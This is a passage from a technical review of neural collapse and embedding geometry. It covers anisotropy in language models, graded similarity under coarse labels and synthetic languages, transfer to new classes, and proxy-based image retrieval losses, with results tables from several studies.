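Machina and Mercer (2024) challenge the claim more directly in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They identify larger Pythia models whose embeddings are close to isotropic, even though they are ordinary transformers trained on next-token prediction. Anisotropy is therefore not inherent to the architecture, though attention may well contribute to it.

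### Recent open models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that strong anisotropy is still common but varies widely between models and layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured five model families. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In OPT, Qwen3, BLOOM and SmolLM3, it rose quickly after the first layers, stayed high, and dropped sharply in the last two layers. XGLM was less regular, and the average dipped to 0.57 in the middle layers of one of its models.

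*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the vectors at the last position of different prompts. The average cosine was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change across layers. The paper left out the last layer, so the Pythia value doesn't contradict Machina and Mercer. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the similarity between words in Llama models jumped in the second layer, then fell, and rose again towards the end. The first paper used one vector per prompt and the second used many words, which may explain why similarity changed little across layers in one and varied in the other.

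Token embeddings vary even more between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared token embeddings from six recent large models and found that those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, were about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

The pattern across layers is evidence against collapse causing the cone. Collapse in image classifiers is strongest in the last layers, but in four of the five families above, the average cosine is highest in the middle of the network and falls just before the head.

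### Centred and uncentred measurements

Most of the apparent conflict between the two literatures arises because collapse measures centre the embeddings, which removes the shared offset that average cosine similarity detects. Wu and Papyan use the same distinction to explain why an earlier study of uncentred word embeddings seemed to contradict collapse.

Centring doesn't fully resolve the discrepancy, since many language models still have concentrated variance after the mean is subtracted. Collapse measures describe only the *class means*, which account for about a tenth to a fifth of the variance in most of Abrahao's models. The means can be well spread while the scatter around them is concentrated in a few directions. Wu and Papyan's measure of even spread also scales every centred class mean to length 1, so it ignores differences in length.

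Three models appear in both Parupudi's and Abrahao's studies. The participation ratio in the table is a share of the feature dimensions.

| Model | Average cosine, uncentred (Parupudi) | Participation ratio, centred (Parupudi) | Within-token variance, centred (Abrahao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.996 | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.580 | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.753 | 0.5% | 80.2% |

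All three models have highly concentrated variance and little collapse, but their average cosines differ greatly. This is consistent with the offset and the degree of collapse being separate properties, though three models are too few to establish that. The columns also describe different vectors, since Parupudi's come from whole sentences and Abrahao's from individual positions in Wikipedia articles.

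The literature lacks a study that reports the average cosine, the participation ratio and the collapse measures for the same set of next-token features, ideally throughout training and with more than one optimizer. Part of this would take little extra work, because Wu and Papyan already had to compute the mean of the class means for each of their models to subtract it, though they don't report its length.

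## Coarse labels and synthetic languages: similarity that the labels do not name

People who store embeddings usually want graded similarity, where a photo of a cat lands close to other cats, fairly close to dogs and far from trucks. A perfectly collapsed classifier cannot provide this because it maps all cats to one point and places every other class at the same distance from that point. A search for one cat would return all the other cats first, tied with each other, and would rank dogs no higher than trucks.

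Real networks stop short of this limit, so what matters in practice is how much graded similarity they keep.

### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for differences that remain within a class. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on these coarse labels. NC1 and NC2, computed for the merged classes, fell as they do in ordinary collapse. If the collapse had been complete, the features would no longer have distinguished an airplane from a dog.

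Early in training, images of the same original class drew together before the merged pairs of classes did. At the end, long after the training error had reached zero, two airplane images were still closer to each other on average than an airplane image was to a dog image. This pattern remained after 1,000 epochs.

To find out how much of the original labelling someone could reconstruct, Yang and colleagues used a four-step test:

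1. Reduce the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together.
2. Split each merged class into two clusters.
3. Train a linear classifier on the original features to predict the ten clusters.
4. Score it on the CIFAR-10 test images, using the best matching between clusters and classes.

The classifier reached over 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A network with identical features for the merged classes would get about 50%. The test assumes that someone knows each class has two parts.

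The accuracy shows that the information is present, but the differences could still be small. Suppose that the airplane and dog means lie on opposite sides of their merged class mean, each offset at right angles to it by a tenth of its length. Their cosine is then 0.98, compared with −0.25 between merged classes. A search that ranks by cosine could still put airplanes ahead of dogs, because only the order matters, but a system that counts every cosine above 0.9 as a match could not separate them. If all five pairs were arranged this way, the directions that distinguish the original classes would account for about 1% of the variance and the participation ratio would stay below 4.1, so measures of variance concentration are of little use for detecting this kind of information.

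### When the fine structure survives

The pairs in this experiment, such as airplanes and dogs, are easy to tell apart, so Yang and colleagues also trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five similar classes. The separation was weaker. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the two-wheelers. When the researchers formed the 20 groups at random, the classes within a group separated much better. This evidence consists of two-dimensional maps, without accuracies, but it suggests a problem for practical use. Real labels tend to group similar things, so the embedding is most likely to miss the distinctions that users most need it to add.

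*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), a theoretical analysis, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that a network trained on coarse labels can barely detect the features that distinguish subclasses by the end of training. It assumes that the subclasses of a class share some features and differ in others. During training, every subclass strengthens the units that detect the shared features, but only one subclass strengthens the units that detect its own distinguishing features. The two results are compatible because airplanes and dogs have few features in common.

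The fine structure appeared in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 but not in VGG, where the merged classes drew together from the start. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this difference. The strength of the fine structure also varied across the nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay they tested. In small two-layer networks trained on artificial Gaussian clusters, it was stronger with wider networks and higher-dimensional inputs, but weight decay made no difference.

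They also prove a theorem about a one-layer network that learns two labels from four such clusters. After a certain number of training steps, examples from the same cluster have much more similar features than examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof covers only an early stage, when the units' inputs are still small, and omits weight decay. The theorem explains why the structure forms, but not why it lasts through the terminal phase.

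### Three synthetic languages

Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two halves with different labels. The features first formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end of training, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. In a simplex frame for 20 labels, every pair of labels would be equally far apart.

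In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this kind of similarity, between examples with different labels, in small transformers. They wanted to explain the semantic structure in language models. Theories such as that of *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) trace this structure to contexts that share several possible next tokens. But a long context rarely occurs twice, so the training text usually gives it only one next token, just as an image has one label. Collapse theory then predicts features that depend only on the label, which leaves the semantic structure unexplained.

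The researchers built three artificial languages with known underlying categories. In each, the model predicts only the last item of a sequence.

| Language | What determines the label | Examples | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | the colour and the shape | 800 | 8 |
| Fixed word order | the categories of the subject and the verb | 10,000 | 100 |
| Tree grammar | the category of one earlier word, which depends on the tree | 2,000 | 16 |

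The first language has two colours and four shapes. Each colour or shape has three variants, such as dark, medium and light red. An input consists of a unique ID number, a colour word and a shape word. The input "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". Under the loss, that label is no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

In the second language, some verb categories are far more common than others, so the labels have unequal frequencies. In the third, brackets mark the structure of a tree, and the last word must belong to the same category as the nearest earlier word that c-commands it. Linguists use the c-command relation to describe which words a pronoun can refer to.

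### The semantic and the collapsed matrix

To track the geometry, Zhao and colleagues computed the dot product of the last-layer features for every pair of training examples and correlated this matrix with two ideal matrices. The semantic matrix counts the attributes each pair shares. In the first language, its entry is 2 for two red circles, 1 for a red circle and a red square, and 0 for a red circle and a blue star. The collapsed matrix has a 1 for pairs with the same label and a 0 for all others. For the second language, they replaced the collapsed matrix with the SELI geometry for unequal classes.

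The ideal matrices for the first language imply the following values after centring.

| | Semantic | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, same label | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine, same colour or same shape | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| Cosine, nothing in common | −0.60 | −0.14 |
| Top-direction share | 40% | 14% |
| Participation ratio | 3.6 | 7 |

The semantic arrangement is more anisotropic than the collapsed one because it uses one direction for colour, three for shape, and none for particular combinations of them. Moving from the semantic to the collapsed arrangement would nearly double the participation ratio but destroy all the graded similarity, so more even variance is not always an improvement. The experiments do not show whether the shared offset also changes, because adding a constant to all the dot products does not change a correlation.

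The two ideal matrices also correlate with each other at 0.71, so a fully collapsed model would still score 0.71 against the semantic matrix. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels.

### From epoch 30 to epoch 10,000

In the first language, the largest model (8 layers and a width of 64) had a clearly semantic geometry at epoch 30, with examples that shared a colour or a shape more similar than examples that shared neither. In some models the correlation with the semantic matrix came close to 1. It then declined, while the correlation with the collapsed matrix kept rising. By epoch 10,000 the features mostly distinguished same-label pairs from all others. The same rise and fall appeared when only examples with different labels were compared, so clustering by label does not explain the early peak.

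The other two languages followed the same course less completely. In the second, some similarity between labels remained at the end, which is partly expected because the SELI geometry does not place all classes at equal angles. In the third, the semantic phase came later (the researchers illustrate it at epoch 200), and its blocks were still faintly visible at epoch 10,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tree structure is harder to learn and favours the coarser arrangement. Another possible reason is that the grammar determines only the category of the last word, so the model has to memorize individual strings to separate words within a category.

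The epoch counts are a poor guide to other training runs. Training on the first language used the whole dataset for each update, so epoch 30 means 30 updates. Training on the other two used a batch size of 512, so their early snapshots come after roughly 600 and 800 updates.

### Model size and layers

Larger models had both a stronger semantic phase and a more complete collapse, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the semantic structure. Width generally mattered more than depth in the second and third languages. In the tree grammar, models with a width of 8 or 16 kept more of their semantic structure than wider ones. This is expected for a width of 8, because a simplex frame for 16 labels needs 15 dimensions.

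The correlation with the collapsed matrix was generally highest in layers near the output. In the first language, earlier and middle layers could keep a gap between related and unrelated labels even as the last layer lost it. In the other two languages, the upper layers often had both a large gap and a strong label pattern. Comparisons of this gap between layers are less certain because it is a difference between raw dot products, which also depend on the length of each layer's feature vectors.

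### Adding the input to the free-features model

The free-features model cannot produce a semantic phase because its features have no connection to the inputs. Zhao and colleagues restore this connection in a model they call the spherical bag of words. Every input item has a trainable vector, and an example's feature is the sum of its items' vectors, scaled to length 1. The feature then goes to the usual linear head with cross-entropy. Each example has its own vector for its ID, as in the free-features model, but shares its colour and shape vectors with other examples.

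Their first theorem describes the first step of gradient descent, with the class vectors fixed as a simplex frame. If the starting scores are roughly balanced, the unscaled feature of class k changes by approximately a multiple of

w_k + m Σ_j s_jk w_j,

where m is the number of examples per class and s_jk is the number of attributes that classes j and k share. The term w_k comes from the ID. The sum comes from the shared vectors, which receive a contribution from every example that contains them. With 100 examples per class, the shared part dominates, and the feature of a red circle moves towards the class vectors of all red shapes and all circles.

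In the colour and shape language, the formula gives these changes a cosine of 0.43 for two red shapes, −0.14 for two circles of different colours and −0.71 for examples with nothing in common. A shared colour raises the cosine more than a shared shape because each colour occurs in four classes and each shape in only two.

The second theorem concerns the end of training. Since every example has a private vector, the model can eventually place each feature anywhere on the sphere, whatever the shared vectors are. Its global minimum is therefore a simplex frame, the same as for free features of length 1. Zhao and colleagues find that without scaling to length 1, the features keep their semantic structure even at convergence.

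Neither theorem covers the steps in between, and the second assumes that gradient descent finds a global minimum. In simulations with 40 examples and 100,000 steps, the model went through both phases whether the class vectors were fixed or trained, so the transition evidently doesn't require attention or many layers. But the model ignores word order, so it can't represent something like the tree grammar.

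### Why one kind of similarity fades faster

In both sets of experiments, the structure of the inputs appears before that of the labels. The later stages differ, probably because of the loss. If red circles and red squares have similar features, a high score for one comes with a high score for the other, so moving their features apart lowers cross-entropy. The difference between the features of an airplane and a dog with the same label doesn't affect cross-entropy if it is at right angles to the class vectors, and only weight decay tends to shrink it.

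Zhao and colleagues suggest that the semantic structure found in earlier image experiments was also temporary. The 1,000-epoch run is evidence against this for structure within classes, since it would amount to about 390,000 updates at a typical batch size of 128, compared with 10,000 in the first synthetic language. The suggestion is harder to rule out for the randomly split classes, because their similarity had weakened by the end of training and might have disappeared later.

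### Stopping earlier

The results on synthetic languages suggest stopping training before the collapse, but the benefit looks smaller on real images. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 epochs and compared distances between classes in its features with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The correlation rose steeply in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then began to fall. The network learned broad categories first, as in the colour example. It reached 95% of its final accuracy on three broad groups (animals, artifacts and everything else) in 6 epochs, but needed 64 for random groups of the same sizes.

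They also trained a ResNet-152 with the settings of Papyan and colleagues. By the end of training, the relations between classes seemed to have disappeared from a two-dimensional map of its features. A map of the class means still showed them at the last epoch, though they had gradually weakened. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) also found an early surge in similarity between class vectors. Cosines between the most similar classes peaked at around epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in vision transformers, then declined and levelled off within a 400-epoch run. Ordinary image training may end long before graded similarity is lost.

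Human judgements give the strongest case for stopping early, although for a different type of similarity. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested which of two distorted image patches a network places closer to the original, and scored its agreement with people. Shallow ResNets whose training stopped within about five epochs scored up to 70.2. EfficientNet-B5, a much more accurate classifier, scored 67.2, and an untrained network scored 64.3. The maximum possible score is 73.9, because people disagree with one another. But the distortions were low-level, such as blur and noise, and the best scores came from networks with an ImageNet accuracy of only 20% to 40%. Agreement with people therefore starts to decline far too early in training for collapse to be the cause.

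For language models, the evidence for stopping early comes only from toy data. The models in these experiments trained on the same synthetic examples up to 10,000 times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text once or a few times and has little chance to memorize it. Real text also contains short, ambiguous contexts, which prevent complete collapse and may help create semantic structure. Zhao and colleagues leave training on fresh data to future work.

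### Taking an earlier layer

If a network has already finished training, one option is to take features from an earlier layer. In the ResNet-50 of Malashin and colleagues, the correlation between WordNet distances and distances between class means was 0.26 after the first of the four stages, 0.44 after the second, 0.62 after the third and 0.61 just before the head. By this measure, features from the third stage captured the structure about as well as the final features, while those from the first two stages captured much less of it. Kumar and colleagues also found that later layers of residual networks matched human judgements better than early ones. The first synthetic language is the only one of these cases in which earlier layers clearly kept relations that the last layer had lost.

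## Reusing classifier features for new classes and image retrieval

Graded similarity also matters when an embedding has to handle classes it wasn't trained on. A shop might take a network trained on ImageNet, keep its features fixed, and fit a new linear head to five photos of each product. An image search engine compares the features directly, without a new head. Researchers disagree about whether neural collapse makes features better or worse for these uses.

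### Class-distance normalized variance

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps. They measure it for one pair of classes at a time with the class-distance normalized variance:

V = (v_1 + v_2) / (2 ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²),

where v_k is the average squared distance between the features of class k and their mean μ_k. If the class means form a simplex frame and all classes have the same scatter, V equals t(K − 1)/(2K), or roughly half of t, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance from the section on balanced classifiers.

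A small V limits the errors of a head that picks the nearest class mean. With two classes, such a head can misclassify an image of class 1 only if its feature is at least half the distance between the means away from μ_1. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 4v_1/‖μ_1 − μ_2‖², which is 4V if both classes have the same variance. For k classes whose means come from n examples each, Galanti and colleagues bound the expected error by

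16 (k − 1) V (1 + 1/n).

This is a loose bound. With five classes and five examples each, it equals 76.8V, so it improves on guessing only if V is below about 0.01.

They then argue in two steps that V stays small on new data. The first step covers new images of the training classes, where the gap in V typically shrinks with the square root of the number of images per class. The second step covers new classes and treats each class as a random draw from a large population, so a feature map that clusters many of the drawn classes will probably cluster others too. Here the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of source classes (those used in training).

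The bound in the second step depends on the smallest distance between any two class means in the whole population, including classes the network has never seen, so it becomes useless if the network maps two new classes to nearly the same place. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and it is the main worry of those who think collapse is harmful.

Experiments testing the theory used convolutional networks trained on between 5 and 60 source classes from four image datasets. The features were then frozen, and a ridge regression head was fitted to random tasks with five new classes. With more source classes, V fell on the new classes and accuracy rose, but V on the source classes tended to be higher because larger classification tasks are harder to fit. The best features for new classes therefore came from networks that had collapsed less on their source classes.

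One of their adjustments also suggests that late training can reduce accuracy on new classes. They chose a network from the first 60 epochs by its accuracy on test images of the source classes, instead of averaging over epochs 90 to 100. With five examples per class, this raised accuracy on new classes by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. They describe the choice as a way to avoid overfitting to the source data and classes.

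### Collapse on training data and on test data

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that most research measures collapse only on training images. They define two versions for new images, both of which must hold for a training set of any size if training continues long enough:

- In strong test collapse, every new image lands on the point that belongs to its most probable class.
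- In weak test collapse, every new image lands on one of the K points, but it may be the wrong one.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic, because it would require a network trained on ten images to classify new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but Hui and colleagues did not find it when they trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps. Within-class variance became very small on the training images in many cases, but stayed well above zero on the test images in every case.

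Collapse can even increase on test images while it decreases on training images. When Hui and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the final variance fell on test images and rose on training images. They expect that the training variance would eventually reach zero at every training-set size. Zhu and colleagues found that networks collapse even on random labels. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore concludes that collapse on training data cannot show that a network generalizes.

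Part of the dispute is about what it means for collapse to generalize. Galanti and colleagues require only that V decrease on new images, while Hui and colleagues require the variance to vanish, so a network can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

Complete test collapse would be bad for transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five, and every new image lands on one of two points. A new head can give each point only one label, so it can identify at most two of the ten kinds, which limits its accuracy to 20%. In general, K points limit accuracy on M equally common classes to K/M.

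Hui and colleagues also tested transfer in networks whose features had collapsed only partly. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10 and a smaller network to separate odd from even digits in MNIST. They then used checkpoints from different stages of training as starting points for learning the original classes. Checkpoints with more collapse on the training images led to lower accuracy.

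This experiment is weaker evidence about stored embeddings than it seems. The researchers retrained all the layers, because a new head on frozen features did much worse. The more collapsed checkpoints had presumably also trained for longer, which could have made them worse starting points for other reasons. The experiment also used only two source classes, which is an extreme case.

### Losses that separate classes more strongly

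Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, provide stronger evidence of harm, from networks with 1,000 source classes. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses or regularizers. They then froze the features and fitted linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers to eight other image datasets. Their measure of class separation is

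R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance overall),

where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine. R² is 1 for completely collapsed features. A shared offset at right angles to centred features of equal length shrinks both averages by the same factor, so R² then reflects scatter within classes and ignores the offset.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on two of the new datasets, which consist of car models and breeds of cats and dogs.

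| Loss | ImageNet | R² | Cars, linear | Cars, nearest neighbours | Pets, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 28.9% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 27.3% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 26.7% | 92.5% |
| Penalty on class scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 22.4% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 19.0% | 91.1% |
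| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 9.1% | 84.7% |

Every alternative loss separated the ImageNet classes more than ordinary cross-entropy did, and most produced features that transferred worse. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation (R²) and average linear accuracy on the new datasets was −0.93.

The losses could differ in ways other than R², so the researchers also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax, a normalized head with biases. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but increased R² from 0.562 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on cars from 45.1% to 25.7%. A weaker network is therefore unlikely to explain the poor transfer.

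None of these networks had fully collapsed. For features of length 1, R² is the share of the variance that lies between classes, so t was about 1.9 for ordinary cross-entropy and about 0.18 for squared error. The harm therefore starts well before collapse is complete. Longer training alone doesn't explain the harm, since the R² of ordinary cross-entropy peaked early and then declined.

Greater separation doesn't always hurt. The normalized losses of Koromilas and colleagues brought networks closer to collapse and improved average accuracy on new tasks. Results are also mixed in few-shot learning, which uses only a few labelled examples per class. Kornblith and colleagues cite one study in which greater class separation improved accuracy and another in which changing the loss reduced separation but improved accuracy.

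### Nine directions for new classes

The number of source classes explains part of the disagreement. Consider a network with ten source classes whose features are h = Ua + c, where a is the output of the previous layer and no ReLU follows. The gradient of the loss with respect to U is a sum of terms of the form

Wᵀ(p − y) aᵀ,

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y the one-hot label. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so Wᵀ(p − y) is always a combination of *differences* between class vectors. Ten class vectors have at most nine independent differences. With weight decay included in the gradient, training settles where λU equals minus the loss gradient, so U can produce variation in only these nine directions.

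This limit applies to every input, so even the features of two classes the network has never seen can differ in at most nine of 512 directions. A ReLU or a residual connection after U removes the strict limit for new images, though fully collapsed training features still span only nine directions.

Nine directions can separate far more than ten classes, but they keep only the differences that lie along them. If the difference between two new classes initially pointed in a random direction of the 512-dimensional space, nine directions would preserve 9/512, or 1.8%, of its squared length on average. The table extends this calculation to other numbers of source classes. Its last column gives the highest possible accuracy on 98 new classes under weak test collapse.

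| Source classes | Directions | Random difference preserved | Accuracy limit, 98 new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 60 | 59 | 11.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 99 | 19.3% | 100% |

Real differences between classes are not random, so a network trained on animals may preserve most of what distinguishes a new animal. Still, the table may help explain why Hui and colleagues found harm with two source classes, while Galanti and colleagues found steady improvement as the number of source classes rose to 60.

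### Related classes and earlier layers

The similarity between source and target classes also matters. Slightly greater class separation consistently helped on only one dataset, the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues used 40,000 images to fit a new head for the ImageNet classes, the features with more class separation did substantially better. They conclude that such features are overfitted to the source classes rather than to the training images.

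The few-shot results of Galanti and colleagues fit this. Two of their benchmarks, CIFAR-FS and FC-100, divide the classes of CIFAR-100 into source and target classes. CIFAR-FS splits them at random, but FC-100 keeps related classes together, so its target classes are less like its source classes. With five examples per class, the same method reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC-100.

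The damage is also mostly confined to the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that the first two thirds of the network computed similar features regardless of the loss. When they retrained all the layers on each new dataset, average accuracy ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4% across losses. The choice of loss therefore matters much more when storing last-layer features than when retraining the network.

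### Variance along the line between two classes

Both sides measure scatter in all directions, but only some of it causes errors. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, count only the variance of a class along the line between two class means:

Ṽ = uᵀ Σ_1 u / ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²,

where u is the unit vector along that line and Σ_1 is the covariance of class 1. If the means are known exactly, the probability of mistaking class 1 for class 2 is at most 4Ṽ. The factor of 4 is the best possible for a bound that uses only the variance.

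Suppose that two class means are 2 apart, and that each class has a variance of 0.01 along the line between them and 1 in each of 100 other directions. V is then 25, which suggests poor features, but Ṽ is 0.0025, so at most 1% of images are misclassified. The variance in the other directions still matters when there are few examples, because it makes the estimated means less accurate.

Luthra and colleagues trained four kinds of self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, for 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Ṽ started between 0.5 and 2 and fell to between about 0.03 and 0.12, while the ordinary measure decreased only modestly. In the limit of many examples, an average Ṽ of 0.03 guarantees an error of at most 12% for a pair of classes.

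Variance in the other directions also lets one embedding serve several tasks. If two labellings of the same images are independent, such as colour and shape, and Ṽ is small for both, the directions that separate their classes must be nearly perpendicular. Otherwise, differences in shape would spread images of the same colour along the direction that separates colours. For two balanced yes-or-no labellings with the same distance between class means and a Ṽ of 0.03, the theorem limits the cosine between the two directions to about 0.35. In networks trained on artificial images with four independent labels, the typical cosine fell close to zero.

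So reducing scatter along the lines between classes is useful, but removing scatter in every other direction destroys information about new classes. A collapsed classifier does both, and these experiments don't show whether a supervised network can be made to do only the first, because none of the networks learned from class labels.

### Measuring image retrieval

Retrieval benchmarks test features on new classes without fitting a new head. In Cars196, for example, networks train on the first 98 car models and are tested on photos of the other 98. Each test photo serves as a query, and a program ranks the other test photos by the cosine between their features and the query's. Recall at k, as *PD-Loss* (2025) defines it, is the share of queries with at least one photo of the query's class among the k nearest. A recall at 1 of 85% means the nearest photo shows the same car model for 85% of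 queries.

The retrieval score depends only on the order of the cosines, so adding the same vector to every centred feature doesn't change the score if the features have equal length and are orthogonal to that vector. Concentrating variance in a few directions can lower recall by removing differences between new classes.

Researchers train retrieval networks with two main families of loss. One family, pairwise losses, compares images with each other. A triplet loss, for example, takes an image, a second from the same class and a third from a different class, and trains the network to place the first closer to the second than to the third. About 8,000 photos of 98 car models give roughly five billion triplets, so training depends on choosing informative ones.

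Proxy losses avoid this by comparing each image with one trainable vector per class, called a proxy, which reduces five billion triplets to fewer than 800,000 comparisons. *No Fuss Distance Metric Learning using Proxies* (2017) introduced the idea and reported that training converged about three times as fast as with earlier methods. A proxy plays the same role as a class vector, so a classifier with a normalized head is also a proxy method. *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (2020) instead compares each proxy with all the images in a batch, which preserves some information about how the images relate to each other.

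### Classification against pairwise losses

Ordinary classification has been hard to beat for image retrieval. On Cars196 with 64 feature dimensions, *SoftTriple Loss* (2019) lists a recall at 1 of 51.5% for a triplet loss and 73.2% for the original proxy loss, and reports that normalized softmax scored about 3 points higher than the proxy loss. Newer pairwise losses have narrowed the gap.

The table gives recall at 1, as compiled by Park, Yoo and colleagues (2026) in *Neural Collapse-Informed Initialization with Perturbation Injection in Classification-based Metric Learning*. All four networks have the same architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet. The datasets contain images of birds (CUB), cars (Cars196), online products (SOP) and clothes (In-Shop).

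| Loss | Type | Birds | Cars | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Similarity | pairwise | 65.7% | 84.1% | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| Normalized softmax | classification | 62.2% | 87.9% | 74.7% | 86.6% |
| SoftTriple | several proxies per class | 65.4% | 84.5% | 78.3% | – |
| Proxy Anchor | proxy | 68.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% | 91.5% |

Normalized softmax was the best of these on cars and the worst on the other three datasets, even though it used 1,024 feature dimensions and the others used 512. Proxy Anchor beat the pairwise loss on all four datasets.

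An earlier comparison, *Significance of Softmax-based Features in Comparison to Distance Metric Learning-based Features* (2017), also found that classification features did better than pairwise ones on cars and worse on products, though it found them better on birds too. The products dataset has about 11,000 training classes with only around five photos each, which may be too few for a classifier to learn each class vector from.

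When losses are compared on different networks, a small difference in results may come from the networks. *Classification is a Strong Baseline for Deep Metric Learning* (2018) found that its classification features performed better at retrieval when the architecture was more accurate on ImageNet. Pretraining data can matter even more. Park and colleagues reported that a ResNet-50 with the Proxy Anchor loss reached 69.7% on birds after pretraining on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 81.8% after pretraining on the much larger ImageNet-21K. On cars, the larger set gave no improvement (86.8%, compared with 87.7% for the smaller set). Overlap with the target classes is a likely reason for the gain on birds, since ImageNet-21K includes many kinds of bird.

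Collapse may be less harmful in retrieval than in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, because retrieval networks usually train further on classes very similar to the test classes. Kornblith and colleagues cite a study by Roth and colleagues in which objectives that produced greater class separation generally also produced higher recall.

### Proxies that start from pretrained directions

Retrieval networks usually start from an ImageNet classifier but give the proxies random starting values. Park and colleagues propose starting each proxy from the direction in which the pretrained network already places its class. Their method has four steps:

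1. Compute the pretrained features of all training images in a class.
2. Set the proxy to the first principal component of these features, scaled to length 1.
3. Train the proxies and a new final layer while most of the network stays frozen, adding a little random noise to the proxies at each step.
4. Train the whole network as usual.

They motivate this with two observations about the pretrained features, both of which they attribute to neural collapse. The features of each bird, car or product class vary less than those of an ImageNet class, and the principal components of different classes in a dataset point in similar directions.

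The evidence for that explanation is weak. Photos of one car model are more alike than photos of one ImageNet class, so their features would vary less even without collapse. The comparison also doesn't account for the distance between classes. Park and colleagues describe the principal components in part of their analysis as uncentred, so a shared offset alone could make the directions similar. Centring the features first would distinguish between the two explanations.

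The method itself works. It improved recall at 1 in all eight comparisons, using networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K for Proxy Anchor.

| Baseline | Birds | Cars | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Anchor, ResNet-50 | 81.8% → 83.2% | 86.8% → 89.2% | 81.8% → 82.1% | 92.0% → 92.5% |
| HypViT, vision transformer | 85.6% → 85.9% | 86.5% → 88.5% | 85.9% → 86.3% | 92.5% → 92.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the starting directions. With the settings that worked best on birds, they raised recall from 81.75% to 82.70%, and adding the noise raised it further to 83.23%. Within-class variance fell by more than between-class variance, so the features became more collapsed as retrieval improved.

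Park and colleagues attribute the gains to preserving the pretrained geometry, and prove an upper limit on how far the proxies drift from their starting directions. They measure drift as the squared distance from the pretrained direction, which was about 2.0 for randomly initialized proxies and between 0.1 and 1.2 for their own. But two unrelated vectors of length 1 in a high-dimensional space have a squared distance of about 2, so the randomly initialized proxies could have had this distance without moving during training.

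Among proxies that started from the pretrained directions, the ones that moved least gave the worst recall. On cars, without noise, recall rose from 80.3% at a drift of 0.16 to 88.7% at a drift of 1.19. The learning rate changed along with the drift, so this doesn't prove that movement helps, but it counts against the idea that proxies should stay close to the pretrained directions, even though those directions seem to be a good starting point.

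### Controlling collapse by layer

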